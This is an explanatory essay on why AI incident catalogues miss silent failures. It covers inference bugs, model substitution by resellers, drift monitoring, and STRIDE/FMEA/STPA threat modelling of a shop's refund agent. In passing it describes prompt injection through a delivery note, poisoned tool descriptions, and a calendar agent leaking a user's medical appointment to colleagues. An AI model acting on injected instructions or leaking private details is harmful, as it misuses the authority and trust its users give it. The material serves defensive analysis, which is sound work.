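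Setting a low temperature, the shop's most obvious precaution, would not prevent the missing-token bug. At a low temperature, the model almost always writes "40" because that token is by far the most probable. If the engine drops "40" before choosing, the next candidate is "400", and lowering the temperature further makes the model more likely to choose it.

A model's output can get worse even when its weights stay the same. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic says it never changes a model's weights without changing the version number. Yet an update to the inference software degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and customers who had specified a fixed version would also have been affected.

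Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the complaints contradicted each other because each fault affected different platforms at different rates. Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

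More complaints followed in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces them to three changes in its coding agent and related products. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. It announced this inside the product, but most users kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent kept editing code with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits.

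The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no problem. After the release, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed the change after four days and now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt.

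InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of the program than the public. It also reports an independent audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 of her session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms she found largely match those it describes. Without her audit, the public would have only the provider's own account of what went wrong.

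OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding agent, Codex, was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no single large cause. The team found slightly worse results on some older hardware, a loss of accuracy after repeated summaries of long conversations, and a sampling bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off, to leave fewer variables to investigate.

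The Codex team missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer who writes as johnzfitch, traces it to a security measure that ran before the program's main code and first reached users on 1 October 2025. The fault was still there when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. The developer reported it, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the measure's release, and OpenAI then fixed it.

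### Is the named model the one that answers?

The providers say all the faults in the postmortems were accidents, but a seller can substitute a cheaper model on purpose. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. They identified 17 such services, which appear in 187 research papers, and tested three of them on eight models each.

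Their main method, fingerprinting, compares a service's answers to a set of chosen questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers looked more like those of a different model than the advertised one. For example, one service's GPT-5 resembled a small open model, GLM-4-9B. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, about one of the 24 combinations would be a mismatch by chance, so most of the 11 are probably real. However, the trial covered only six set-ups, and a match doesn't prove which model was running or that the seller intended to deceive anyone.

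The largest loss of accuracy was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through each of the three shadow services. The fingerprint check identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. One possibility is a changed setting, which would mean that customers can get a different system even when the model is the right one.

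Ordinary benchmarks can also miss a substitution. One service's GPT-4o mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score within two percentage points of each other on a test of graduate-level science, so a team that ran only that test would see almost no difference. On a mathematics competition, Qwen gets only 3%, while GPT-4o mini gets 14%.

These results are a poor guide to established providers, because shadow services are mostly run by people who don't disclose their identity. However, any seller can adapt to being tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes sellers who recognise benchmark questions and use the genuine model only for those, or who mix two models at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that is harder to recognise because it uses natural questions and sends each one only once.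 *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still describes audits that rely only on a model's output as having limited robustness.

According to *API-TAIL* (2026), honest providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, so an auditor can mistake an unusual configuration for a different model. The paper's test allows for such differences. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it raised false alarms on at most 6.9% of audits of honest services. When a seller substituted another model for one request in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

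### A hash for the settings the shop can see

The shop can detect changes to its own settings without any statistics. On the day it approves the agent, it writes out every setting in a fixed order and computes a hash of the list:

h = H(model name, system prompt, sampling, tool schemas, permissions, filters, index)

The shop computes the hash again before each run. A different hash means a setting has changed, and a separate hash for each setting shows which one. The shop should compute the hashes from the settings the agent is using, because a file in its code repository may differ from what is running. It should also store the approved hashes where the people who edit the settings cannot reach them, because otherwise an intruder could change both.

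A hash doesn't show whether a change matters. OpenAI's team found that its software had started adding two extra line breaks around the description of the tools. A hash of that text would have changed completely, but the team concluded that the line breaks had no effect on performance. Hashing the retrieval index would set off even more alarms, since the index changes whenever somebody updates a document. The shop could instead approve a list of sources and editors for the index and record each rebuild.

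The hash also covers only what the shop can see. The word "latest" has the same hash whichever model it points to, and a misrouted request or a compiler bug changes nothing on the shop's side. Signing and attestation could extend the check to the provider's servers if the provider offers them, but otherwise the shop has to test the model's answers.

### How many test prompts are enough?

Suppose the shop has 500 test conversations with known correct outcomes. The agent gets 460 of them right (92%) on the day the shop approves it and 445 (89%) a month later. A provider that sent one request in ten to a model with a score of 62% would cause a fall of exactly this size. The usual test divides the difference between the two scores by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

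z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, p̄ is their average and n is the number of prompts in each run. The result is

z = 0.03 / √(2 × 0.905 × 0.095 / 500) ≈ 1.6

At the conventional 5% threshold, z has to reach 1.96. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would still turn up in about one comparison in ten, so the shop cannot conclude much from it. The shop also cannot conclude that the agent is fine, because a test with 500 prompts per run would detect a true fall of three points only about 37% of the time.

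To detect such a fall 80% of the time, the shop needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which is 7.84 × 0.1715 / 0.0009, or about 1,500 prompts per run. Smaller changes are much more expensive to find. A fall from 92% to 90.5% would take about 5,600.

The shop can get more out of 500 prompts if it compares the answers one by one. Suppose 25 answers went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right, which again lowers the score from 460 to 445. McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed:

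z = (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10) ≈ 2.5

That passes the threshold easily. The advantage depends on most answers staying the same from one run to the next, which is more likely at a low temperature. If 50 answers had got worse and 35 had got better, z would be back at about 1.6.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that tested an unchanged agent every day at the 5% threshold would get about 18 a year and would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more prompts, which raises the cost. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats cost as a separate goal from accuracy because monitoring has to run repeatedly.

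Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record those values. After repeating this, they compare the averages from two periods:

S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

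where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in each period and m is the number of different tokens. One token is enough because most changes to a model shift nearly all its probabilities slightly. In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method could detect changes as small as a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a short algebra benchmark.

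The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is about 0.86 a year for each endpoint, so a company that uses one model for a year has a fair chance of seeing at least one. The researchers had no list of true changes to check their results against. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

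Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter return these probabilities, so many companies cannot use the method. It also doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in the response to "x" may have no effect on refunds. The researchers suggest using it as a first alarm. The shop could run the cheap test every hour and its 1,500 conversations only when that test detects a change.

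### Why catalogues have so few silent failures

When a failure sets off an alarm, an engineer finds the cause and leaves a bug report that others can cite in a catalogue. A silent failure sets off no alarm, so someone first has to suspect a problem. Pandey and Singh call the result a survivorship bias in the engineering record, because engineers mostly find and fix the bugs that monitoring can detect.

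Suspicion that a model has gotten worse is weak evidence on its own. Willison notes that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, so a provider has some reason to discount them. Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints of early 2026 from normal variation, as it had the year before.

A company that does find the cause may have no reason to publish it. If the shop discovers that a colleague raised the temperature, it will probably lower it again and correct the refunds. It has no faulty product to report, and a public account would only embarrass it. Providers publish short notices more often than explanations. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, named three affected services, but its first update gave no cause, so a cataloguer could record from it that something had happened but not what kind of failure it was.

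The small number of silent failures in a catalogue is therefore poor evidence that they are rare. Even sensible rules about what counts as evidence reduce the number recorded. *FailureAtlas* excludes general complaints such as "the model got worse". In early August 2025, a Claude user whose requests went to the wrong server could have correctly made that complaint but reported little else.

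## How can gaps be found by analysing the system?

Engineers can find gaps in a catalogue before a failure, such as a wrong refund, happens. They list what could go wrong in a system, then check whether each item has an entry in any catalogue. Three well-known methods for making this list produce different results even for something as small as the shop's tool call to refund €40 for a kettle.

### STRIDE: what could an attacker do here?

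An analyst using STRIDE, a Microsoft method, starts with a data-flow diagram of the people, programs and data stores in a system and the data that moves between them. For the refund, the diagram would include the customer, the agent software, the tool executor, the payment service, the order database and the log of tool calls. The analyst then checks each element of the diagram for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE, as Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* explains. Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007) pairs each threat with the security property it violates. It also recounts that Microsoft used to ask people to brainstorm and found that some structure worked much better.

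| Threat | Property violated | Question about the refund call | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Could somebody pose as the agent? | A thief uses its credential |
| Tampering | Integrity | Could somebody change the amount on the way? | A malicious router rewrites the call |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Could somebody deny having asked for the refund? | The payment log names only the agent |
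| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Could an outsider read the call? | A rented gateway handles it in plain text |
| Denial of service | Availability | Could somebody stop refunds? | An attacker floods the payment service |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Could somebody get a refund they have no right to? | An injected delivery note uses the agent's authority |

Only the repudiation question adds a problem to the three wrong refunds described at the start. The customer could get the €40, then deny having asked for it and demand a new kettle. The refund would be correct, but the shop could not prove that the customer requested it, because the payment log shows only the agent's credential and the shop's own staff could have edited the transcript.

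Microsoft says the six categories are written from an attacker's viewpoint. An analyst who uses only these categories therefore has no reason to record the gateway's faulty counter, which damaged tool calls even though no attacker was involved.

### Failure mode and effects analysis: what happens when a part fails?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from industries such as aerospace and car manufacturing. As *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the steps, a team lists what each part of a system should do, then the ways each part could fail to do it, the causes, and the effects on the part and on the whole system. The team then scores every failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice. The product of the scores is the risk priority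 number:

RPN = S × O × D

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI and includes tool timeouts and changes to a tool's interface among the failures to consider. This short analysis of the refund call includes both, with invented scores.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Joins the arguments of two calls | The tool receives an amount the model did not write | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |
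| Lookup tool | Renames the price field after an update | The agent cannot find the price and the refund is late | 3 | 6 | 8 | 144 |
| Payment service | Confirms so late that the executor tries again | The customer gets €40 twice | 5 | 6 | 4 | 120 |

The table includes the gateway because the team has to ask how each part of the system can fail. The team can list it without imagining an attacker or a bad decision by the model.

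#### Why the product of the scores means little

The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. An article in Quality Digest points out that even addition requires equal distances between the numbers.

In the table, the gateway failure ranks above the double payment, 144 to 120. But the severity scale only establishes that the gateway failure is worse. If the team had labelled the milder severity 7 instead of 5, the order of the severities would be the same, and the double payment would score

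7 × 6 × 4 = 168

and move to the top. The ranking depends on a choice of labels that has no meaning of its own.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes further oddities, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles. The product of the three scores can range from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values are possible, and the second highest is 900. Some values can represent very different risks; 120, for example, can come from 24 different combinations of scores. The same small change can also have uneven effects. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 and scores of 8, 3 and 8 both give 192, but adding one point to severity raises the product to 256 in the first case and only 216 in the second.

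Multiplication would make sense if the shop had real quantities. Suppose the gateway failure costs €360 and happens once in 10,000 refunds, while the double payment costs €40 and happens once in 500. The expected costs are 3.6 cents and 8 cents per refund, so the shop should deal with the double payment first. But the shop has no such figures before anything has gone wrong, which is presumably why teams use scores. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) still ranks agent failures by multiplying severity, probability and exposure, despite the criticism of this practice.

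This objection matters more to someone deciding what to fix than to someone looking for gaps, who can ignore the numbers and use the list of failure modes.

### STPA: when would this action be unsafe?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands in a system rather than its parts. It is based on safety researcher Nancy Leveson's model of accidents. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises the idea, most accidents in complex software start with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

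The analyst decides which losses matter, works out which conditions, called hazards, could lead to them, and draws a diagram of who controls what. The next step is to look for unsafe control actions, which the *STPA Handbook* defines as those that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Its main example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, which are necessary on landing but dangerous during a normal takeoff, so whether a braking command is safe depends on when it is given.

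There are four ways a command can be unsafe. The refund is the command here, and the agent is its controller.

| Way of being unsafe | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way but never makes the call. |
| Given | The agent refunds the kettle after the warehouse has sent a replacement. |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the customer's original payment has cleared, and that payment then fails. |
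| Stopped too soon or continued too long | This applies only to continuous actions, and a refund is a single event. The agent's permission to refund is continuous, though, and may outlast the case. |

In the replacement example, the customer gets both €40 and a new kettle. The agent and the warehouse each followed their own instructions, and the customer may not have asked for anything improper. The handbook warns of such coordination problems wherever two controllers act on the same process without controlling each other.

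Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious case when they adapted STPA to agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. A calendar agent has three tools, which list events, change events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason. There is no attacker, and each tool does what it should.

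Doshi and colleagues anticipate such leaks by listing everyone the agent affects, what each person values, and what losing it would mean. They then look for behaviour that could cause the loss and write rules against it that software outside the agent can enforce. One rule keeps private details of an event away from the email tool. An automated search of a mathematical model of the system found leaks only when the rules were absent, though it was limited to sequences of a certain length. The researchers had not yet built the software to apply the rules to a real agent. They also limited the approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do. The shop's agent is narrow enough, and it would be easy to write a rule that it must check for replacements before every refund.

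### What each method adds

| Candidate entry | STRIDE | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer denies having asked for a refund | Finds it, under repudiation | Misses it, because every part worked | Misses it, because the refund was correct |
| The gateway joins the arguments of two calls | Misses it, because nobody attacked | Finds it, as a failure of the gateway | Finds the wrong amount but at first misses the gateway |
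| The customer gets both a refund and a replacement | Misses it, because nobody attacked | Misses it, because every part worked | Finds it, as a refund that is unsafe in context |

A method "misses" a problem here if it doesn't prompt the analyst to think of it. A good analyst might think of all three anyway. STPA might also lead the analyst to the gateway eventually. The first control diagram can leave out the equipment that carries a command, but the analyst adds detail in a later step, when looking for the causes of each unsafe action.

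Comparisons on other systems show a similar division. *A system safety approach* (2019) found that STPA identified more causes than FMEA for a radiotherapy machine. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applied a security version of STPA to a ship's controls and found 17 unsafe commands. An attacker who had taken over the engine controller could cause some of them, but the analysis could not identify how the attacker would take it over. It also neglected confidentiality. STRIDE was good at listing the attacks on each component, so the study suggests using STRIDE's results as input to STPA. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) reports similar advice from other researchers, who found that STPA alone can miss essential security issues.

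### Three techniques on one company's system

There is little evidence on how well such methods work for real systems that contain a language model. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, provide some from a small or medium-sized company. They searched the research literature, screened 337 papers down to eight, and chose three techniques:

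- **The AI-as-a-Service framework** applies lists of STRIDE threats to groups of assets such as data and models.
- **ADMIn** is organised around attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is a software tool that suggests threats from existing collections, including ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange.

The company's system reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them. It has ten processes, three of which use a language model, and 27 data flows. The researchers applied the techniques themselves, to only four of the processes and the data going in and out of them. They then compared the results with the 2025 edition of OWASP's language-model list. One of the list's ten categories, which covers the databases used to look up documents, did not apply.

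| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded Consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply Chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper Output Handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
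| Excessive Agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System Prompt Leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All three techniques missed five of the nine relevant categories. Coverage was strongest for threats involving inputs and interaction with the model, and weakest where an analyst had to consider suppliers, people or what happens to the output. These gaps are a problem for the shop because Excessive Agency is the category closest to its refund tool, and the malicious LiteLLM packages belong under Supply Chain.

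Seven members of the company's development team rated the techniques after reading a report on the results. They had not used any of the techniques, so the scores are first impressions. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average on all seven questions, including effort and the ability to find AI-specific threats, even though it found the same four categories as ADMIn. One participant said that the team on its own would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services, so even a technique that adds nothing to a catalogue can be useful to a company.

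Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge that a single system is a weak basis for generalising. They also had to judge which OWASP category each threat fit, and they left the category blank when the match was unclear, which may have lowered the counts.

The study's more serious limitation for finding gaps in a catalogue is that it measures how much of OWASP's list each technique can reproduce. A technique would get no credit for finding a threat that the list lacks. ThreatFinderAI is especially unlikely to find one because its suggestions come from existing catalogues.

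### Comparing one catalogue with another

A crosswalk can also reveal gaps. If an entry in one catalogue has no counterpart in another, either the second catalogue lacks something or the two have different scopes.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, used this test to build a list of threats to MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. They went through the protocol's specification and asked at each point what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They compared every candidate with the two OWASP Top 10 lists, MITRE's ATT&CK and earlier research, and sorted it into one of three groups:

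- **Covered:** an existing entry fully describes the mechanism, so the candidate gets no new identifier.
- **Partial:** a category exists but is too imprecise for MCP. The candidate gets an identifier and an explanation of what it adds.
- **Novel:** no adequate description exists.

The researchers merged candidates with the same root cause and point of attack, and split those that had different mechanisms or needed different defences. They also removed candidates without evidence of a successful attack, which left 38 threats.

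The "partial" group is useful because a crosswalk with only yes and no can hide gaps. Shen and colleagues give the example of a poisoned tool description. Anyone who has to place it in ATT&CK will probably choose "Supply Chain Compromise", although the mechanism is entirely different, and the crosswalk then has no blank cell to show the gap. By contrast, a tool that turns malicious after the shop has approved it fits several entries in OWASP's agentic list, but none precisely.

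A blank cell in a crosswalk also needs interpretation, because it shows a gap only in the lists compared. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, matched eight classes of attack on agents with OWASP's language-model list, ATLAS and a taxonomy from the technology company Cisco. Seven had a counterpart in at least one of them, but the eighth, repudiation and tampering with records, had none. The customer who denies asking for a refund is an example of repudiation, so a crosswalk and a STRIDE analysis identify the same candidate gap, which is encouraging. However, OWASP's longer guide to agentic threats, which was not part of the comparison, has an entry on repudiation. A new entry in one of the three lists could borrow from that guide.

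A cataloguer can tell a gap from a difference of scope by checking the missing item against the second catalogue's rule for what it includes. By that test, the employee who raised the temperature is outside the scope of ATLAS, but it would be a gap if ATLAS had no entry for an intruder who did the same.

Crosswalks need updating as both catalogues change, and even a current one can only show what at least one of the catalogues contains. No major catalogue lists configuration drift by name, so comparing them entry by entry would not reveal it.

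### How one product gets three coverage figures

People often reduce a crosswalk to a percentage, the share of a list's entries that a product or catalogue matches. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), by a security team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, shows how much this figure depends on the list. It describes a filter that checks messages to an agent and its responses, and the taxonomy of 185 risk variants on which the filter is based. The team compared this taxonomy with three OWASP lists.

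| OWASP list | Entries matched | Coverage | Unmatched entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model Top 10 (2025) | 8 of 10 | 80% | Supply Chain, Misinformation |
| Guide to agentic threats (version 1.1) | 8 of 17 | 47% | Nine |
| Agentic Top 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% | ASI04, ASI07, ASI08, ASI10 |

The paper reports three figures, including the 80% that a salesperson could truthfully quote and the 47% that a competitor could, and lists the matched entries. The team says the other entries are unmatched because the filter examines one message at a time and cannot detect threats that develop across several agents or in the surrounding system.

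Coverage also depends on the edition of the list. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses version 1.0 of the same guide to agentic threats, which had 15 entries. All eight of SingGuard's matches are numbered 15 or lower, so if the numbering stayed the same, the same product would cover 53% of the older version, six percentage points more than it covers of the newer one.

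The number of entries also depends on how finely a list divides its subject. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) catalogues 55 threats and acknowledges that the total is partly a result of its fine categories, several of which overlap. It keeps them separate because insurers refer to the underlying OWASP and MITRE entries, and because two similar attacks can fall under different insurance policies. Those are sensible reasons to keep a long list, but they make the number of entries a poor basis for a coverage percentage. Splitting each of the two unmatched entries in the language-model list into five would lower SingGuard's coverage from 80% (8 of 10) to 44% (8 of 18).

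A match with a catalogue entry is also weak evidence of a strong defence. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* counts 11 of 25 OWASP categories as represented in its tests, but one attack is enough to represent a category, whatever other variants exist. SingGuard's taxonomy matches the OWASP entry on tool misuse, but a call to refund €400 for a coffee machine looks ordinary. If the customer had complained about a kettle, a filter that sees only the call could not detect the error.

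A coverage figure is still useful to someone who knows the list, its version and what counts as a match, but the names of the unmatched entries are usually more informative. The shop would learn more from reading that a product does not address supply chains than from any of the three percentages.

### What a grid cannot express

All of these methods use some kind of grid. STRIDE pairs the parts of a system with six types of threat, FMEA pairs parts with ways they can fail, and STPA pairs commands with four ways a command can be unsafe. An analyst can fill in every cell and still miss a problem that doesn't fit any row or column.

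A data-flow diagram and an FMEA can both miss the raised temperature. A temperature is neither a part nor a flow of data in the diagram, so it gets no row. In an FMEA, the engine that uses the new temperature is working as configured, so it has not failed. The shop could solve this by giving each setting its own row, but only if somebody thinks to include settings.

Choosing a different system to analyse can have the same effect. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an AI tool that carries out safety analyses, including the software around the model and the engineer on call. The hazards it found included an unlogged call to the model, two documents attributed to different model versions, and governing rules that changed between runs. The last two are very close to configuration drift. An analysis of the model alone would not have found them, because they are properties of the tool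 around it.

Researchers have also changed the columns. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six letters but widens their meaning, so that tampering includes contaminating training data and elevation of privilege includes persuading a model to ignore its restrictions. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds threats specific to AI agents. Widening the existing categories preserves a familiar checklist, but it can make "tampering" so broad that two analysts use it for unrelated problems. Adding columns is clearer but makes the grid larger. Both changes help people look for threats that are already recognised. Analysts can notice an empty row, as they did with the one for model behaviour in *FailureAtlas*, but the grid gives them no way to notice a row that was never included.

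Experts can overlook ordinary failures in this way. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams do an FMEA of the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with 22 incidents that staff at the same hospitals had reported. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed. With STPA, the teams would have had to consider omitted doses, because one of its four columns covers withheld actions.

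## What do incident records show that expert judgement misses?

The antibiotics study compared the problems experts foresaw with the incidents staff reported. OWASP (2026) made a much larger comparison of this kind for the new edition of its language-model Top 10, published on 3 August. In every earlier edition, practitioners ranked the risks by vote. This time the project leads also collected 7,714 incident records, which differed sharply from the vote on prompt injection and misinformation.

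### A vote and 6,639 incidents

The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, the project built classifiers to assign each record to a category and found that 6,639 records contained enough detail to sort.

The other 1,075 records, about 14%, had too little detail to sort into a category, and so too little to show that a category is missing. They could still have changed the order, because if people describe one kind of incident more vaguely than others, that kind will be undercounted.

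The vote made up 75% of the ranking and the incidents 25%. The project leads gave the vote more weight so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn the judgement of people who do the work (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026). The incidents were still enough to move an entry noticeably when the vote and the records were far apart.

| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | Vote and incident records |
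|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by number of incidents |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Both supported a higher position |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Voters gave more weight to runaway costs |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by number of incidents |

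Voters may have changed their minds since 2025, so a change in an entry's rank since then doesn't show what the incident data contributed. Unbounded Consumption rose furthest, and Help Net Security attributes its rise to the voters.

ReversingLabs and Invicti give the two weights but not the formula. The simplest formula would average an entry's positions:

score = 0.75 × position in the vote + 0.25 × position by number of incidents

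Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but no higher than eleventh by incidents, so its combined score would be at least 3.5. If Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked second in both, its score would be 2 and it would have taken first place. In that case, OWASP must have used another rule. It may have averaged scores instead of positions, which would favour an entry that won the vote by a wide margin. Or the leads may have adjusted prompt injection's position by hand, although ReversingLabs writes that the balance between vote and data determined every final position.

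Neither account gives an error rate for the classifiers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of a language model's labels for ten incidents against labels that human experts had agreed on. Ten incidents are enough for a pilot but too few for a firm result. If a classifier got nine of the ten right, its true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

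Classification errors affect rare categories most. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of the 6,639 records concern prompt injection. A classifier finds 70 of them but also wrongly labels 1% of the other records as prompt injection. It would report about 135 cases, nearly half of them wrong.

### Could good defences explain the low count?

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on number of incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database.

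That is a plausible reason, but there are others. The number of records depends on five things:

records = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that reach a database × share labelled as prompt injection

A low incident count for prompt injection could mean that few attacks succeed or that few are attempted. Defences mainly affect the share that succeed, yet Invicti writes that low counts mean the defences are working. To support that claim, OWASP would need figures for attempts as well as successes. Companies' logs of blocked injections would help, as would evidence that the same attacks succeed much more often against poorly defended agents. If low counts are always taken to mean that defences are working, they can never be evidence against ranking prompt injection first.

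OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications has better data on how common each flaw is. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) says the web list draws on more than 2.8 million applications, so it is possible to calculate what share of them had a particular flaw. Incident collections don't allow this calculation because they don't include the total number of systems.

The explanation also fits poorly with the project's own advice to assume that the model will be fooled. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that attackers improve their injections faster than models learn to detect them. The explanation and the advice could both be right if companies mostly limit the damage. An agent that can refund no more than €40 might follow instructions injected into a delivery note without causing a loss that anyone would report. Injections would then succeed often but produce few records.

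Labelling could also explain much of the gap. Respan says that Excessive Agency covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. A €400 refund caused by an injected note could go under Prompt Injection because of its cause, or under Excessive Agency because the agent had too much freedom. If the note made the agent send a stranger the customer's address, Sensitive Information Disclosure would fit too. People who report vulnerabilities often describe the harm and leave out the cause, as MITRE suggested in its entry on badly set temperatures. A classifier that gives each record one label would therefore probably classify many injections by the harm they caused.

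OWASP's own work partly supports this. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers another of the project's reports, published less than two months before the Top 10. That report also draws on vulnerability records, as well as vendor advisories and breach reports. Prompt injection could easily drive most agent failures and still be rare in the Top 10's data if many attacks start with an injection but are recorded in the databases under another name.

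Some injections will also go unnoticed, because a refund triggered by an injection looks normal in the payment log. Others will be noticed but never published, since CVE leaves out problems in one company's own set-up. Good defences may well explain some of the low count, but we can't tell how much from the count alone.

### Why misinformation ranked so high

The expert vote and the incident records differed most on misinformation, which OWASP defines as wrong or misleading output credible enough to influence a person, a program or an agent. The project leads argue that voters underestimated it because models now do more than answer questions. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. The shop's agent does similar harm when it refunds the wrong item by mistake.

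OWASP looks for reasons to distrust the low count for prompt injection but mostly accepts the high count for misinformation, although the same five factors apply to both. A customer can notice a false answer without any technical knowledge, and a database of AI harms is a natural place to report one. Misinformation therefore probably has a better chance of being recorded than an injection does.

The vote and the incident record also measure different things, as the engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs. Voters say what worries them, while the record covers harm that has already happened. Security practitioners may have known that false answers were common but regarded them as a quality problem. They may also have considered severity, which a simple count does not measure. The attack on LiteLLM counts as one incident whether it led to nearly 47,000 downloads, as Help Net Security reports,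 or more than twice that number, as PyPI counted.

The incident record is still a good reason to rank misinformation higher. Reporting bias can exaggerate how common a problem is relative to others, but the incidents did happen. The record is better evidence that voters ranked misinformation too low than that it belongs near the top.

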